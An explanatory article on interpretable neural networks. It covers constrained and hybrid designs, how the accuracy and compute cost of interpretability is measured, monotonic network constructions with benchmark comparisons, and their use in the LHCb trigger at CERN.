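# Constrained and hybrid neural networks as interpretable models: how they work and what they cost

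## What it means to build interpretability into a neural network

An interpretable neural network is designed so that people can understand how it turns an input into an output. Most neural networks are not interpretable. They store what they have learned in thousands to billions of numbers, and reading those numbers reveals almost nothing about why a loan application failed or why a scan was flagged as suspicious. Researchers can train an ordinary network and explain it afterwards with a separate method, or they can restrict or rearrange the network before training so that at least part of it is readable as it stands. The second approach may reduce accuracy or require more computing power. People have argued about how large these drawbacks are, and whether they are avoidable, since at least 2001, when the statistician Leo Breiman described a conflict between accuracy and simplicity.

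### Networks, layers and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies every input it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum alone and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. With a single layer of units between input and output, the whole network is

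f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is the list of inputs, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ hold the constants. Without the activation function, any stack of layers would collapse into one weighted sum.

The bend at zero makes networks flexible but hard to interpret. For example, a unit might have weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. If the second input is 1, raising the first input from 1 to 2 raises the unit's output from 0 to 2. If the second input is 3, the same step changes nothing, because the sum does not get above zero. So the first input's effect cannot be read from its weight alone, and a network has many such units feeding into one another.

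Training sets a network's weights using a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. A program works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Developers then test the network on examples not used in training. Neither the training nor the test favours weights that people can understand.

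Most language models use a larger design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each position in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each layer adds to the hidden state twice, once through an attention module that brings in information from other positions and once through a small network of the kind above that transforms each position separately. For each token y in its vocabulary, the model then multiplies the final hidden state h, number by number, by a stored list W_y and sums the products to get the token's logit, ℓ_y = h·W_y. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives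 a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6.

### Explaining a network afterwards, or building it to be read

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. LIME, for example, makes altered copies of a single input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP splits a single prediction into one contribution per input feature.

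In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected to using separate explanations of black box models when the stakes are high. She argued that an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%. Even perfect agreement would not guarantee that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches the computation that produced the output. Her example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so an explanation that uses race could reproduce the predictions quite well even though the model did not use race.

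It is hard to establish how bad post-hoc explanations are in practice, partly because the measures of their quality are unreliable. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, rebuilt models' predictions by adding up the effect that an explanation assigns to each input, then scored the rebuilt predictions on unseen data. No method was best on all 13 real and 9 synthetic datasets. SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence plots (curves of the average prediction at each value of one input) when the inputs were independent, and did best on real data with related inputs. When Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations, some established quality metrics ranked the damaged version above the intact one. Their own test compares outputs, though, so it would not expose the race-based explanation in Rudin's example.

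*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a causal criterion for models that are readable by design: the readable components must be part of the computation, so that editing them changes the output. This is a modest requirement, because a component can meet it even when unreadable parts of the network do most of the computation.

### Constraining the network, or joining it to something readable

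One way to make a neural network interpretable is to limit what it can learn. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) describes this using two sets. H is the set of all models the network could become without restrictions, and H_I is the subset that a given audience would accept as interpretable. Training searches only H_I. The limit might be that the output never falls when a chosen input rises, that each input has its own separate effect, or, in weight-sparse transformers, that almost all weights equal zero.

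A constraint built into a network's design holds for every input, including untested ones. Developers can instead add a penalty to the loss that grows when the network breaks a rule, but this is weaker because the trained network may still break the rule for some inputs. Similarly, Lee (2025) points out in *Introducing the Neuroexplicit Models Blog* that networks given expert knowledge only through training are still ordinary networks, with no formal guarantee that their outputs will be consistent with that knowledge.

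The other route is to build a hybrid model, which combines a learned component that stays opaque with one that people can read. An engineer can write down a physical equation and train a network to learn only the equation's error. A hybrid can also use rules for the clear cases and a black box, a model too complicated for people to follow, for the rest. An image classifier can predict through a concept bottleneck, a layer of units that stand for named concepts.

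In a hybrid model, the readable component may account for only part of the computation. Some concept models include a side channel, an unlabelled path that bypasses the named concepts, because the concepts alone miss information the task needs. Gao and colleagues still count these models as interpretable by design, but say they give up some of the match between explanation and computation for better performance. The size of this loss depends on the trained model and can only be determined by measuring it.

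### Four meanings of "interpretable"

People use the word "interpretable" for properties of very different strength. The weakest is a mathematical guarantee about the model that holds for all inputs. For example, when a model of house prices is monotonic in floor area, adding floor area while keeping everything else the same never lowers the predicted price. The guarantee doesn't show how much floor area affects the predicted price, and the rest of the network may still be hard to understand. Rudin puts such models at the lightly constrained end of a spectrum that runs to full transparency.

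Models that amount to a readable curve or rule are close to the transparent end. An additive model computes its output as a sum of separate functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each of one input or sometimes of a pair. Plots of these shape functions show the complete model. A rule list can be read directly. One that Rudin reprints consists of only three rules and a default. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everybody else.

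Language models are far too large for this, but their outputs can still be broken down exactly. A logit is a weighted sum of the hidden state, so splitting the hidden state into parts also splits the logit. If h = k + u, then ℓ_y = k·W_y + u·W_y. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) use this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* to attribute each predicted token partly to named concepts. This breakdown covers only the last step and doesn't explain how the earlier layers produced k.

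Answering that question requires a traceable mechanism called a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to carry out one specific task in steps a person can follow. In one line of work that Barez and colleagues survey, a circuit counts as a success if it recovers the full model's performance on a set of examples of that task. It may explain the task in great detail without explaining anything else the model can do.

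### Measuring the cost

The interpretability cost is the accuracy a developer loses, or the extra computing a developer uses, to get a readable model. It depends heavily on the model used for comparison. For example, if a hospital's readable model correctly predicts whether a patient will return within a month for 840 of 1,000 test patients, the accuracy lost depends on how many the other model gets right.

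| Comparison model | Correct out of 1,000 | Apparent cost of the readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, based on one weighted sum | 820 | None: a gain of 2 points |
| Ordinary network with the same number of weights | 845 | 0.5 points |
| Ordinary network ten times larger, with ten times the computing | 870 | 3 points |

Suppose also that the same-sized ordinary network had already reached 840 after one hour of training, and the readable model took eight. Then the readable model is just as accurate but takes eight times as much computing to train. All of these answers are correct. Comparing the readable model with the same-sized network comes closest to isolating the effect of the constraint, while comparing it with the large network shows what the hospital would give up if it could afford either. A weak readable model can also distort the comparison. Rudin asks whether it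 is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with deep learning from 2018 and conclude that readable models are less accurate.

Real comparisons vary as widely. Steerling-8B, the language model that Madsen and colleagues built, averages 33.6% on six benchmarks after its final training stage. LLaMA2 7B, an ordinary model of similar size, averages 27.9%, and LLaMA3 8B averages 55.4%. These models differ in training data and computing as well as design, so neither gap measures how much the interpretable design affects the scores.

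To isolate the effect of built-in interpretability, researchers have to hold something equal across the models they compare. Equal data is the natural choice when examples are scarce, as with patients. Equal size is easy to get wrong because the interpretable parts add weights. The five small language models in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) share the same core transformer but range from 4.21 million to 9.78 million parameters in total.

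Another option is to match an ordinary model's performance by using more computing in training. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer that passes its information through a small number of active features at each layer. It reached a loss of 2.808 on held-out text after 20 billion tokens, while an ordinary transformer reached 2.828 after 3 billion. The interpretable model also did slightly better on standard benchmarks, but those scores don't reflect the extra computing, which Mack and colleagues estimate at 8 to 14 times as much to train.

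The cost of interpretability also depends on how strict the designer makes the constraints, so a single figure is incomplete. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) varied how freely the attention heads of a 29-million-parameter language model could exchange information. Full separation raised the loss by 8% over an ordinary model, while a looser setting raised it by only 2.5%. These results are two points on a curve relating accuracy to interpretability. The best such curve is the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which neither accuracy nor interpretability can be improved without reducing the other. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) uses this frontier to define cost. For rule lists, Rudin describes a training objective that adds a penalty for each rule. A penalty of 0.01 means giving up one percentage point of training accuracy to have one rule fewer. Drawing the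 frontier requires a numerical measure of interpretability, and there is no agreed measure for image classifiers or language models.

### Is the cost unavoidable?

In statistical theory, an interpretable model can be either less or more accurate than an unrestricted one. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, still presents accuracy and explainability as generally moving in opposite directions, but the theory does not support so general a claim. Dziugaite and colleagues divide a trained model's error into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best function in the set that training searches. Estimation error is the additional error that arises because training on a limited sample selects some other function. Shrinking the set from H to H_I cannot reduce the approximation error, and can raise it by removing the best function. It can reduce the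 estimation error, since a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit accidents of the sample.

Rudin's 2018 paper, published in a journal in 2019, argues that interpretable models may lose little or no accuracy in many cases, because many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman had named this the Rashomon effect. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the Rashomon set as every model f for which Loss(f) ≤ Loss(f*) + ε, where f* is the best model and ε is a small tolerance. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains an interpretable model, whose training loss would be at most ε higher than the best model's.

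In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin states two conditions that the argument needs. The set must be large enough to contain a ball of functions, meaning a good model and everything close to it. Simple functions must also approximate complex ones well enough that at least one simple function falls inside the ball. Noise helps make the set large. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), random variation in the outcomes makes complex models generalise worse, so analysts move to a simpler class, where a larger share of the models performs about as well as the best one.

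The evidence for tabular data is good. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three-rule list above has error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 factors that US courts use. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, which improved accuracy further. Both examples are Rudin's own, and both involve outcomes that no model could predict perfectly. She also argues only that a readable model is likely to exist, and acknowledges that finding one can be computationally hard.

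The argument is least convincing for images and text. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023) points out that large, complex models produced many of the breakthroughs in vision, speech and language. Rudin agrees that such networks dominate vision and language, and attributes this to a lack of noise. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, so a nearly perfect classifier can exist, and fewer models perform nearly as well.

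This explanation seems incomplete for text. The next word of a sentence is often uncertain, and the scaling formula that Madsen and colleagues fitted to ordinary language models includes a loss of about 1.9 per token that neither more weights nor more data would remove. Noise of that kind ought to produce many equally good models. The requirement that simple functions approximate complex ones is the more plausible obstacle, since no short rule list or sum of single-input curves comes close to what a large transformer computes.

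For images, Rudin uses a different standard of interpretability. She describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical head or throat. These networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they derive from. A person can check the comparisons and see how the network weighs them, but a deep network still computes the similarities. An interpretable model can match the black box's accuracy in this case because the standard is weaker than the one a three-rule list meets.

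## Networks whose output can only rise with an input

A guarantee that covers every input is the weakest of the four kinds of interpretability, and a simple rule about signs can build one into a network. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) describe two university applicants who differ only in their test scores. Admitting the one with the lower score and rejecting the other would look unfair. Making the network monotonic in the test score rules out this result, which an ordinary network can produce for some pairs of applicants.

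Sometimes the direction of an effect is certain. The physical model in *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025) includes an internal energy that rises with entropy and falls with volume. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) models the probability that a patient has had an event by time t, which cannot fall as t grows. In lending and admissions, the direction is closer to a policy, since people expect a higher salary to support a larger loan regardless of the historical data.

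### The sign rule

*Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2023) traces the simplest construction to a 1993 paper by Archer and Wang. Every weight must be zero or positive and every activation function must be non-decreasing, but the constants (biases) can take any value.

The proof goes layer by layer. If no entry of an input x′ is smaller than the matching entry of an input x, each first-layer unit's weighted sum is at least as large for x′ as for x, because the weights are non-negative and the added constant is the same for both. A non-decreasing activation function keeps this order, so the first layer's outputs are also at least as large for x′. These outputs are the second layer's inputs, so the same argument applies to each later layer, up to the final output. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives this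 proof by induction.

Training can push a weight below zero, so designers usually store an unrestricted number v and use v² or |v| as the weight. The proof depends only on signs, so the guarantee holds however badly training goes. It also holds under dropout, which switches off random units, because dropout only multiplies weights by zero or a positive number. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, checked 200 versions of a monotonic network with units dropped this way and found no violations.

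Designers rarely know the direction of every input's effect, so Runje and Shankaranarayana label each input 1 (rising), −1 (falling) or 0 (free). In the first layer, a weight w on that input becomes |w|, −|w| or stays w, respectively. All later weights must be non-negative, because each hidden unit may mix constrained and free inputs. In a model of house prices, for example, floor area could be labelled 1, distance from a station −1 and year of construction 0. Another arrangement passes the free inputs through an ordinary network of any design, then feeds the results into the constrained layers.

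### Why ReLU causes a problem

The sign rule seriously limits networks that use ReLU as the activation function, because it stops them from representing diminishing returns, though they can still represent accelerating ones. ReLU is convex, meaning that its graph only bends upwards. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and applying ReLU to the result keeps it convex. The whole network is therefore convex, however many units or layers it has.

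For example, take the target min(x, 1), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 0, 1 and 2 its values are 0, 1 and 1. A convex function f must satisfy

f(1) ≤ (f(0) + f(2)) / 2

If f is within e of the target at all three points, then f(0) is at most e, f(1) is at least 1 − e, and f(2) is at most 1 + e. So 1 − e ≤ (1 + 2e)/2, which gives e ≥ 0.25. The line 0.25 + 0.5x achieves this error, and no larger network can do better.

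The limit also affects free inputs that enter through the first layer. Their weights can have either sign, but the output is still convex in them. As one of these inputs increases, the output can fall and then rise, but it can't rise and then fall.

Runje and Shankaranarayana demonstrated the problem with the curve x³ between −1 and 1, where the left half bends downwards. Increasing the number of hidden units from 2 to 32 barely improved the fit. Tan trained constrained networks on data generated with the curve log(1 + x) and compared the recovered curves with the true one, all scaled to run from 0 to 1. The typical error was 0.244 with ReLU and 0.036 with tanh, an S-shaped activation function. The ReLU curve still had a correlation of 0.94 with the true one, so looking only at correlation would have missed most of the failure.

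S-shaped functions such as tanh and the sigmoid avoid the convexity limit because they curve upward for negative inputs and downward for positive ones. Daniels and Velikova proved in 2010 that a network with non-negative weights and sigmoid units can approximate any continuous monotonic function of k inputs on a bounded region, using at most k hidden layers. However, these networks are hard to train because sigmoid outputs are always positive, so the weighted sums passed to the next layer are often large enough to reach the nearly flat part of its sigmoids. Small changes to the weights then have almost no effect, which slows training.

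In *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) measured the average gradient, or how strongly the output responds to small changes in the weights, in untrained networks 128 units wide. With sigmoid units the gradient was small and fell with depth, from 0.0019 at four layers to 0.00099 at ten. Non-negative ReLU networks had the opposite problem, with the gradient growing from 3.54 to 3,311. A sigmoid network's output also has a ceiling, so it levels off outside the range of the training data even if the real trend continues.

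### Adding units that bend the other way

A flipped ReLU unit, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), fits the example exactly. It gives 0, 1 and 1 at the three points and equals min(x, 1) everywhere. The general form is −ReLU(−z), which keeps a negative sum unchanged and replaces a positive one with zero. This function never falls, so the layer-by-layer proof still applies, but it bends downwards, whereas ReLU bends upwards.

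Runje and Shankaranarayana divide the units of each layer among three activation functions: the original, its flipped version, and a bounded one made by joining pieces of the other two. With ReLU, the bounded unit clips its sum to between −1 and 1. Their proof that the network can approximate any continuous monotonic function uses only the bounded units, because a clipped line with a very steep slope is almost a step, and Daniels and Velikova's argument uses only steps. In experiments, networks made mostly of unbounded units trained more easily and gave better results, and they needed far fewer layers than the theorem provides for.

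Sartor and colleagues showed that ordinary ReLU units are enough if every weight is zero or negative. Each such layer reverses the direction of the effect, so an even number of layers gives an output that rises. The flipped unit above is already a network of this kind: multiply x by −1, add 1, apply ReLU, multiply by −1 and add 1. More generally, if the tables A and B contain no negative numbers,

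−A · ReLU(−Bx + b) = A · [−ReLU(−(Bx − b))]

A pair of layers with non-positive weights around a ReLU is equivalent to a pair with non-negative weights around a flipped ReLU. A four-layer network with non-positive weights is therefore equivalent to one with non-negative weights whose three hidden layers alternate between flipped and ordinary ReLUs.

Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers can fit any finite set of data points consistent with a monotonic function. The proof orders the points by target value. If point j has a higher target than point i, then j must be larger in at least one input, so a boundary with non-negative coefficients can separate the two. A first-layer unit with very large weights acts as a switch at that boundary. The second layer combines these switches to mark, for each point, a region that contains it but no point with a higher target. From those regions, the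 third layer marks, for each point i, the set of points whose targets are at least as high as i's. The last layer starts from the lowest target and adds the increase to the next target for each further set that contains the input. These increases are never negative, so the result is a step function that never decreases and passes through all the points. With enough points, it can approximate any continuous monotonic function as closely as required.

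The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but the network it describes is enormous. With one switch per pair, 1,000 points could need almost 500,000 units in the first layer. The proof also doesn't show that training will find the weights. If the constants start at zero and the inputs are positive, non-positive weights make every first-layer sum negative or zero. Every ReLU then outputs zero, so the gradients for the weights are zero and training can't adjust them.

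For their experiments, Sartor and colleagues used a layer with no sign restriction:

output = W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b

Here σ is the activation function, W⁺ keeps the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Raising x raises σ(x) and lowers σ(−x), but the negative weights on σ(−x) turn that decrease into an increase. The layer is therefore monotonic for any weights, and the sign of each weight determines which way its contribution bends.

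### Minimums, integrals and lookup tables

Other constructions avoid the convexity limit without mixing activation functions. A min-max network, which Sill introduced in 1997, computes groups of weighted sums with non-negative weights. It takes the largest sum in each group and then the smallest of those results, or the other way round. Raising an input can't lower any of the sums, so it can't lower the output either. For example, min(x, 1) has x in one group and the constant 1 in the other. These networks can approximate any continuous monotonic function, but Runje and Shankaranarayana describe them as very difficult to train and unused in practice. Tan credits a smoother version from 2024 with fixing this. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) extends the idea by passing each group's maximum through a small monotonic network before taking the minimum.

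Wehenkel and Louppe took a different approach in 2019. They trained a network g whose output is always positive and used it as the slope of the function they wanted:

f(x) = c + ∫₀ˣ g(t) dt

The weights inside g can have any sign. To approximate min(x, 1), g would stay close to 1 until x reached 1 and then drop towards zero. A computer has to estimate the integral by evaluating g at many points. Tan points out that with several inputs, the guarantee holds only up to the error of that estimate.

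A lattice is a lookup table that interpolates between its entries. The designer picks a few key values for each input, and training sets an output for every combination of them. To make the lattice monotonic, training keeps each entry at least as large as the one at the next lower key value. For example, a table with entries 0, 1 and 1 at x = 0, 1 and 2 reproduces min(x, 1) over that range. Maya Gupta and colleagues described monotonic lattices in 2016, and You and colleagues combined many of them into deep lattice networks a year later. According to Runje and Shankaranarayana, these were the most widely used monotonic networks in practice by 2023.

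The main drawback of a lattice is its size. A single table with K key values for each of D inputs has K^D entries, so 20 values for each of 10 inputs would require about 10 trillion entries. Deep lattice networks use many smaller tables instead, but still need a lot of parameters to perform well.

Another construction limits the network's Lipschitz constant (the most the output can change per unit change in input) and then adds a rising straight line. A network at CERN uses it to select particle collisions.

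### Penalties, and how to check them

These designs all enforce hard monotonicity, meaning that their structure rules out violations. Soft monotonicity relies on a penalty in the loss instead. *PenDer* (Gupta, Marla and colleagues, 2021; a different team from the one behind lattices) penalises slopes with the wrong sign at the training examples and increases the penalty during training if violations persist. The same method can impose a curvature, such as diminishing returns, by penalising the second derivative.

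PenDer was compared with a lattice and an unconstrained network on three datasets. The law school model had to predict higher chances of admission for higher scores on the LSAT entrance test. The used-car model had to predict lower prices for higher mileage, and the airline model had to predict that customers were less likely to buy an extra as its price rose. Both of these declines had to flatten out as mileage or price increased. The table includes the share of test cases in which the prediction moved in the required direction at every value tried.

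| Dataset and measure | Unconstrained | Lattice | PenDer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school: accuracy | 75.24% | 74.87% | 74.87% |
| Law school: correct direction | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Used cars: average error | $1,941 | $2,080 | $1,982 |
| Used cars: correct direction | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| Airline extras: accuracy | 66.55% | 64.28% | 66.39% |
| Airline extras: correct direction | 51% | 100% | 100% |

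In the law school case, the constraint reduced predictive performance only slightly, even though the unconstrained network had violated it for more than half of the applicants. The lattice satisfied the constraint, but its output did not vary with the LSAT score. Its average slope was zero, compared with 0.07 for PenDer and 0.14 for the unconstrained network. A flat line never falls, so a monotonicity guarantee does not show that the input has any effect, which needs a separate check.

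PenDer's perfect scores come from a finite set of test cases with one input varied at a time, so they don't guarantee monotonicity. Liu and colleagues show that such a check can miss violations. They trained a network with a monotonicity penalty on the COMPAS dataset of criminal records, where 4 of the 13 inputs should only raise the output. For one person in the data, the output behaved correctly when they varied each of the four inputs separately, but lowering the inputs in combination could raise it. The separate checks missed this because they covered only four lines through that person's data point.

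Tan's tests suggest that violations can be common. The networks had 24 inputs, one for each step of a sequence. Across about 129,000 pairs of test inputs, ordinary networks broke the rule on 38.5% to 40.4% of pairs, networks trained with a penalty on 34.5% to 35.6%, and networks with built-in constraints on none. In more than half of the pairs, exposure rose at a single step, and only about 1% of the pairs came from a deliberate search for failures. On random increases, the rate for penalised networks was 6% to 7% on one of the two datasets and 28% to 29% on the other. Tan used a single penalty strength, whereas PenDer raises it as needed, so a stronger penalty might have reduced violations further, with some loss of accuracy.

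Liu and colleagues train a network with a penalty and then prove that it is monotonic. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the slope with respect to an input is the sum of fixed contributions from the units that are switched on. If one unit contributes 3 and another −2, the slope is 1 when both are on but −2 when only the second is. The network is then monotonic only if no permitted input switches on the second unit alone. A mixed-integer solver, a program for optimisation problems that include yes-or-no variables, searches for the lowest slope that any permitted input can produce. If that slope is zero or higher, the network is monotonic. Otherwise, Liu and colleagues increase the penalty and train again.

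A network that passes the check has a guarantee as strong as one built in by design, but only over the range of inputs checked. Sartor and colleagues still class the method as soft, which is fair insofar as nothing ensures that a given training run will produce a network that passes. The method also takes a lot of computation. Exact solutions become impractical at around 1,000 yes-or-no variables, though a lower bound on the slope is enough if it isn't negative. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues check two layers at a time and require every pair to be monotonic, which brings back some of the restrictions they wanted to avoid.

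### Benchmark results

Researchers often compare monotonic networks on the same five datasets. Three are classification tasks (COMPAS, loan default and heart disease), and the other two involve predicting the number of comments on a blog post and a car's fuel economy in miles per gallon. Fewer than half of the inputs in each dataset have a required direction: 4 of 13 for COMPAS, 5 of 28 for loans, 2 of 13 for heart disease, 3 of 7 for cars and 8 of roughly 280 for blogs. The first row of the table comes entirely from Runje and Shankaranarayana, and the other rows combine their parameter counts with results that Sartor and colleagues collected. Lower is better in the two error columns.

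| Network | Parameters (COMPAS / blog / loans) | COMPAS accuracy | Blog error | Loan accuracy | Car squared error | Heart accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, 2023 table | 23,112 / 8,492 / 8,502 | 67.3% | 0.168 | 65.1% | – | – |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid, 2025 table | – | 69.3% | 0.154 | 65.2% | 10.31 | 89% |
| Min-max | 42,000 / 27,700 / 29,000 | 67.8% | 0.163 | 64.9% | 10.14 | 75% |
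| Deep lattice | 31,403 / 27,903 / 29,949 | 67.9% | 0.161 | 65.1% | 13.34 | 86% |
| Certified (Liu and colleagues) | 23,112 / 8,492 / 8,502 | 68.8% | 0.159 | 65.2% | – | – |
| Mixed activations (Runje and Shankaranarayana) | 2,317 / 1,101 / 177 | 69.2% | 0.154 | 65.3% | 8.37 | 89% |
| Limited Lipschitz constant | – | 69.3% | 0.160 | 65.4% | 7.58 | 90% |
| Sign-dependent units (Sartor and colleagues) | – | 69.5% | 0.149 | 65.4% | 7.34 | 94% |

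On COMPAS and loans, the choice of construction hardly matters. Most surprisingly, the oldest method, plain non-negative weights, came within 0.2 percentage points of the best network on both datasets when used with sigmoid units, and was close on blogs too. The repairs made more difference for heart disease and for cars, where the typical error (the square root of the figure in the table) fell from about 3.2 to 2.7 miles per gallon.

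The parameter counts also need some caution. Runje and Shankaranarayana's loan model has 177 parameters, and the certified network has 48 times as many. But they used an automated search to choose the size of their own networks and took the other networks' figures from earlier work, so smaller versions of those networks might have performed just as well. They also averaged only the best five of ten runs, which raises their reported accuracy.

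Neither paper includes an unconstrained neural network, so these results show which monotonic design is best but not how much requiring monotonicity reduces performance. The PenDer results give one estimate of that reduction, and Tan gives another, using synthetic data in which the true relationship is always monotonic. The measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. With 50,000 training sequences, the constrained network's AUC on five kinds of data was between 0.0004 lower and 0.0023 higher than that of the better of two unconstrained sequence networks, so the constraint reduced AUC by essentially nothing in this setting. The constrained network had 548 parameters, and the larger unconstrained one had 12,961.

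### What learning adds when both models are constrained

Tan argues that it is often more useful to compare a constrained network with the monotonic models lenders already have than with an unconstrained network. Lenders summarise a borrower's history by hand, for example as the highest balance in the past six months, and feed the summaries into decision trees with a required direction for each one. If every summary rises with every balance, so does the final score. The constrained network instead learns its own summaries under the same constraint.

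Tan's network reads a sequence of exposures, such as the amount of credit in use at each of 24 time steps, and keeps only two running numbers:

e_t = α·e_{t−1} + g₁(x_t)

m_t = max(m_{t−1}, g₂(x_t))

The network computes two numbers from its 24 inputs. The first is a total in which older values fade at a rate set by α, a number between 0 and 1. The second is the highest value so far. Training sets α, the rising curves g₁ and g₂, and a rising function that combines the two numbers into a score. Every step preserves order, so the score never falls when an input rises. People can plot the two curves and read off α, which makes this network much easier to interpret than the sign rule alone would.

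The learned summaries added very little accuracy. When Tan varied how quickly the effect of past exposures faded, the network beat one set of hand-made summaries by up to 0.019 AUC. This largest gap occurred when none of the set's fixed fading rates was close to the true one. A second set, modelled on what lenders use, was only 0.0004 behind the network in the same case. Trees that used both sets together were never more than 0.0037 behind.

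The network did worse when the outcome depended on something its two running numbers could not represent. When risk depended on the longest unbroken run of high exposures, its AUC was 0.806, against a best possible 0.833. When risk depended only on the early part of the sequence, its AUC was 0.689, against a best possible 0.761. Constrained trees that received all 24 raw values reached 0.823 and 0.760, but they needed more data. With 1,000 training sequences instead of 50,000, their AUC was 0.018 lower than the network's on one of the standard tasks. Adding the missing summary to the network by hand, such as the length of the longest run, raised its AUC to the best possible in both cases. These results all come from artificial data, and real borrowers' histories may contain patterns that neither approach was designed to handle.

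### True and false assumptions

The effect of a monotonicity constraint on accuracy depends mostly on whether the real relationship is monotonic. If it is, the constraint removes only wrong functions from the set that training searches. In the terms that Dziugaite and colleagues use, the approximation error stays the same and the estimation error can fall. The benefit should be greatest when data is scarce. None of the comparisons with unconstrained networks described here found a large gain, but they all used at least 50,000 training examples, so they are a poor test of this.

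A true constraint can also help with inputs outside the range of the training data. Tan multiplied all the test exposures by eight without changing the outcomes. The constrained network's AUC fell by 0.039, compared with 0.054 and 0.116 for the two unconstrained sequence networks.

A false constraint causes an error that more data cannot remove. Suppose a disease affects 3% of underweight people, 1% of people of medium weight and 3% of overweight people, and the groups are the same size. Among models whose predictions never fall as weight rises, the one with the lowest squared error predicts 2%, 2% and 3%. It predicts twice the true risk for the middle group and understates the risk for the underweight group by a third. The model's curve would look sensible to anyone who shared the assumption. Comparing the model with an unconstrained network trained on the same data is an easy way to find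 such mistakes.

But a loss of accuracy doesn't prove that the assumption is false. On the airline data, the lattice lost 2.3 percentage points relative to the unconstrained network, while PenDer lost only 0.2 with almost the same shape imposed. Most of the lattice's loss must therefore come from the lattice itself. In some uses, monotonicity can also be required whether or not the assumption is true. Tan treats it as a requirement for credit scoring models regardless of their accuracy, partly because it means that taking on more debt can never improve a borrower's score.

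## A monotonic network that selects particle collisions at CERN

The construction that limits a network's Lipschitz constant and adds a rising straight line was designed for LHCb, one of the experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. LHCb produces far more data than it can store, so software called the trigger decides in real time which proton collisions to keep and permanently discards the rest. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021) designed the network for this software in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, and LHCb has used it since Run 3, the collider's third period of data-taking, began in 2022.

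### What the trigger looks for

Bunches of protons cross inside LHCb and produce visible collisions about 30 million times a second. *Applications of Lipschitz monotonic NNs to the LHCb Run 3 trigger system* (Delaney, 2024) puts the raw data at 15,000 petabytes a year and the storage capacity at 30, so the trigger has to discard 99.8%. A fast stage on about 500 graphics processors roughly reconstructs the particles' tracks and passes on around a million crossings a second. A slower stage then reconstructs those crossings in full and saves about 100,000 a second.

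The topological trigger belongs to the slower stage and accounts for more of its output than any other selection. It looks for beauty hadrons, particles that contain a b quark. These live for about 1.6 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), long enough to travel about a centimetre before they decay. They are also heavy, so their decay products tend to have large transverse momentum (momentum at right angles to the beam). The trigger therefore combines tracks into pairs and triples that seem to start from a common point away from the collision, and a network scores each combination.

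*Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) lists nine inputs for pairs of tracks and 17 for triples. The output must rise with four of the nine and seven of the 17. Most of these are transverse momenta, and the other is the smallest impact-parameter χ² among the tracks, which is large when every track clearly misses the collision point.

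Physicists impose these directions because an unconstrained network, trained on simulated data, learns to reject extreme displacement. Few beauty hadrons live longer than about 10 picoseconds, while particles that hit detector material can create new tracks very far from the collision, so extreme displacement is more common in the background than in the signal. Rejecting it maximises the number of beauty decays kept but loses the longest-lived ones, which are often the most useful to study. It would also lose any undiscovered long-lived particles, which no training sample can include.

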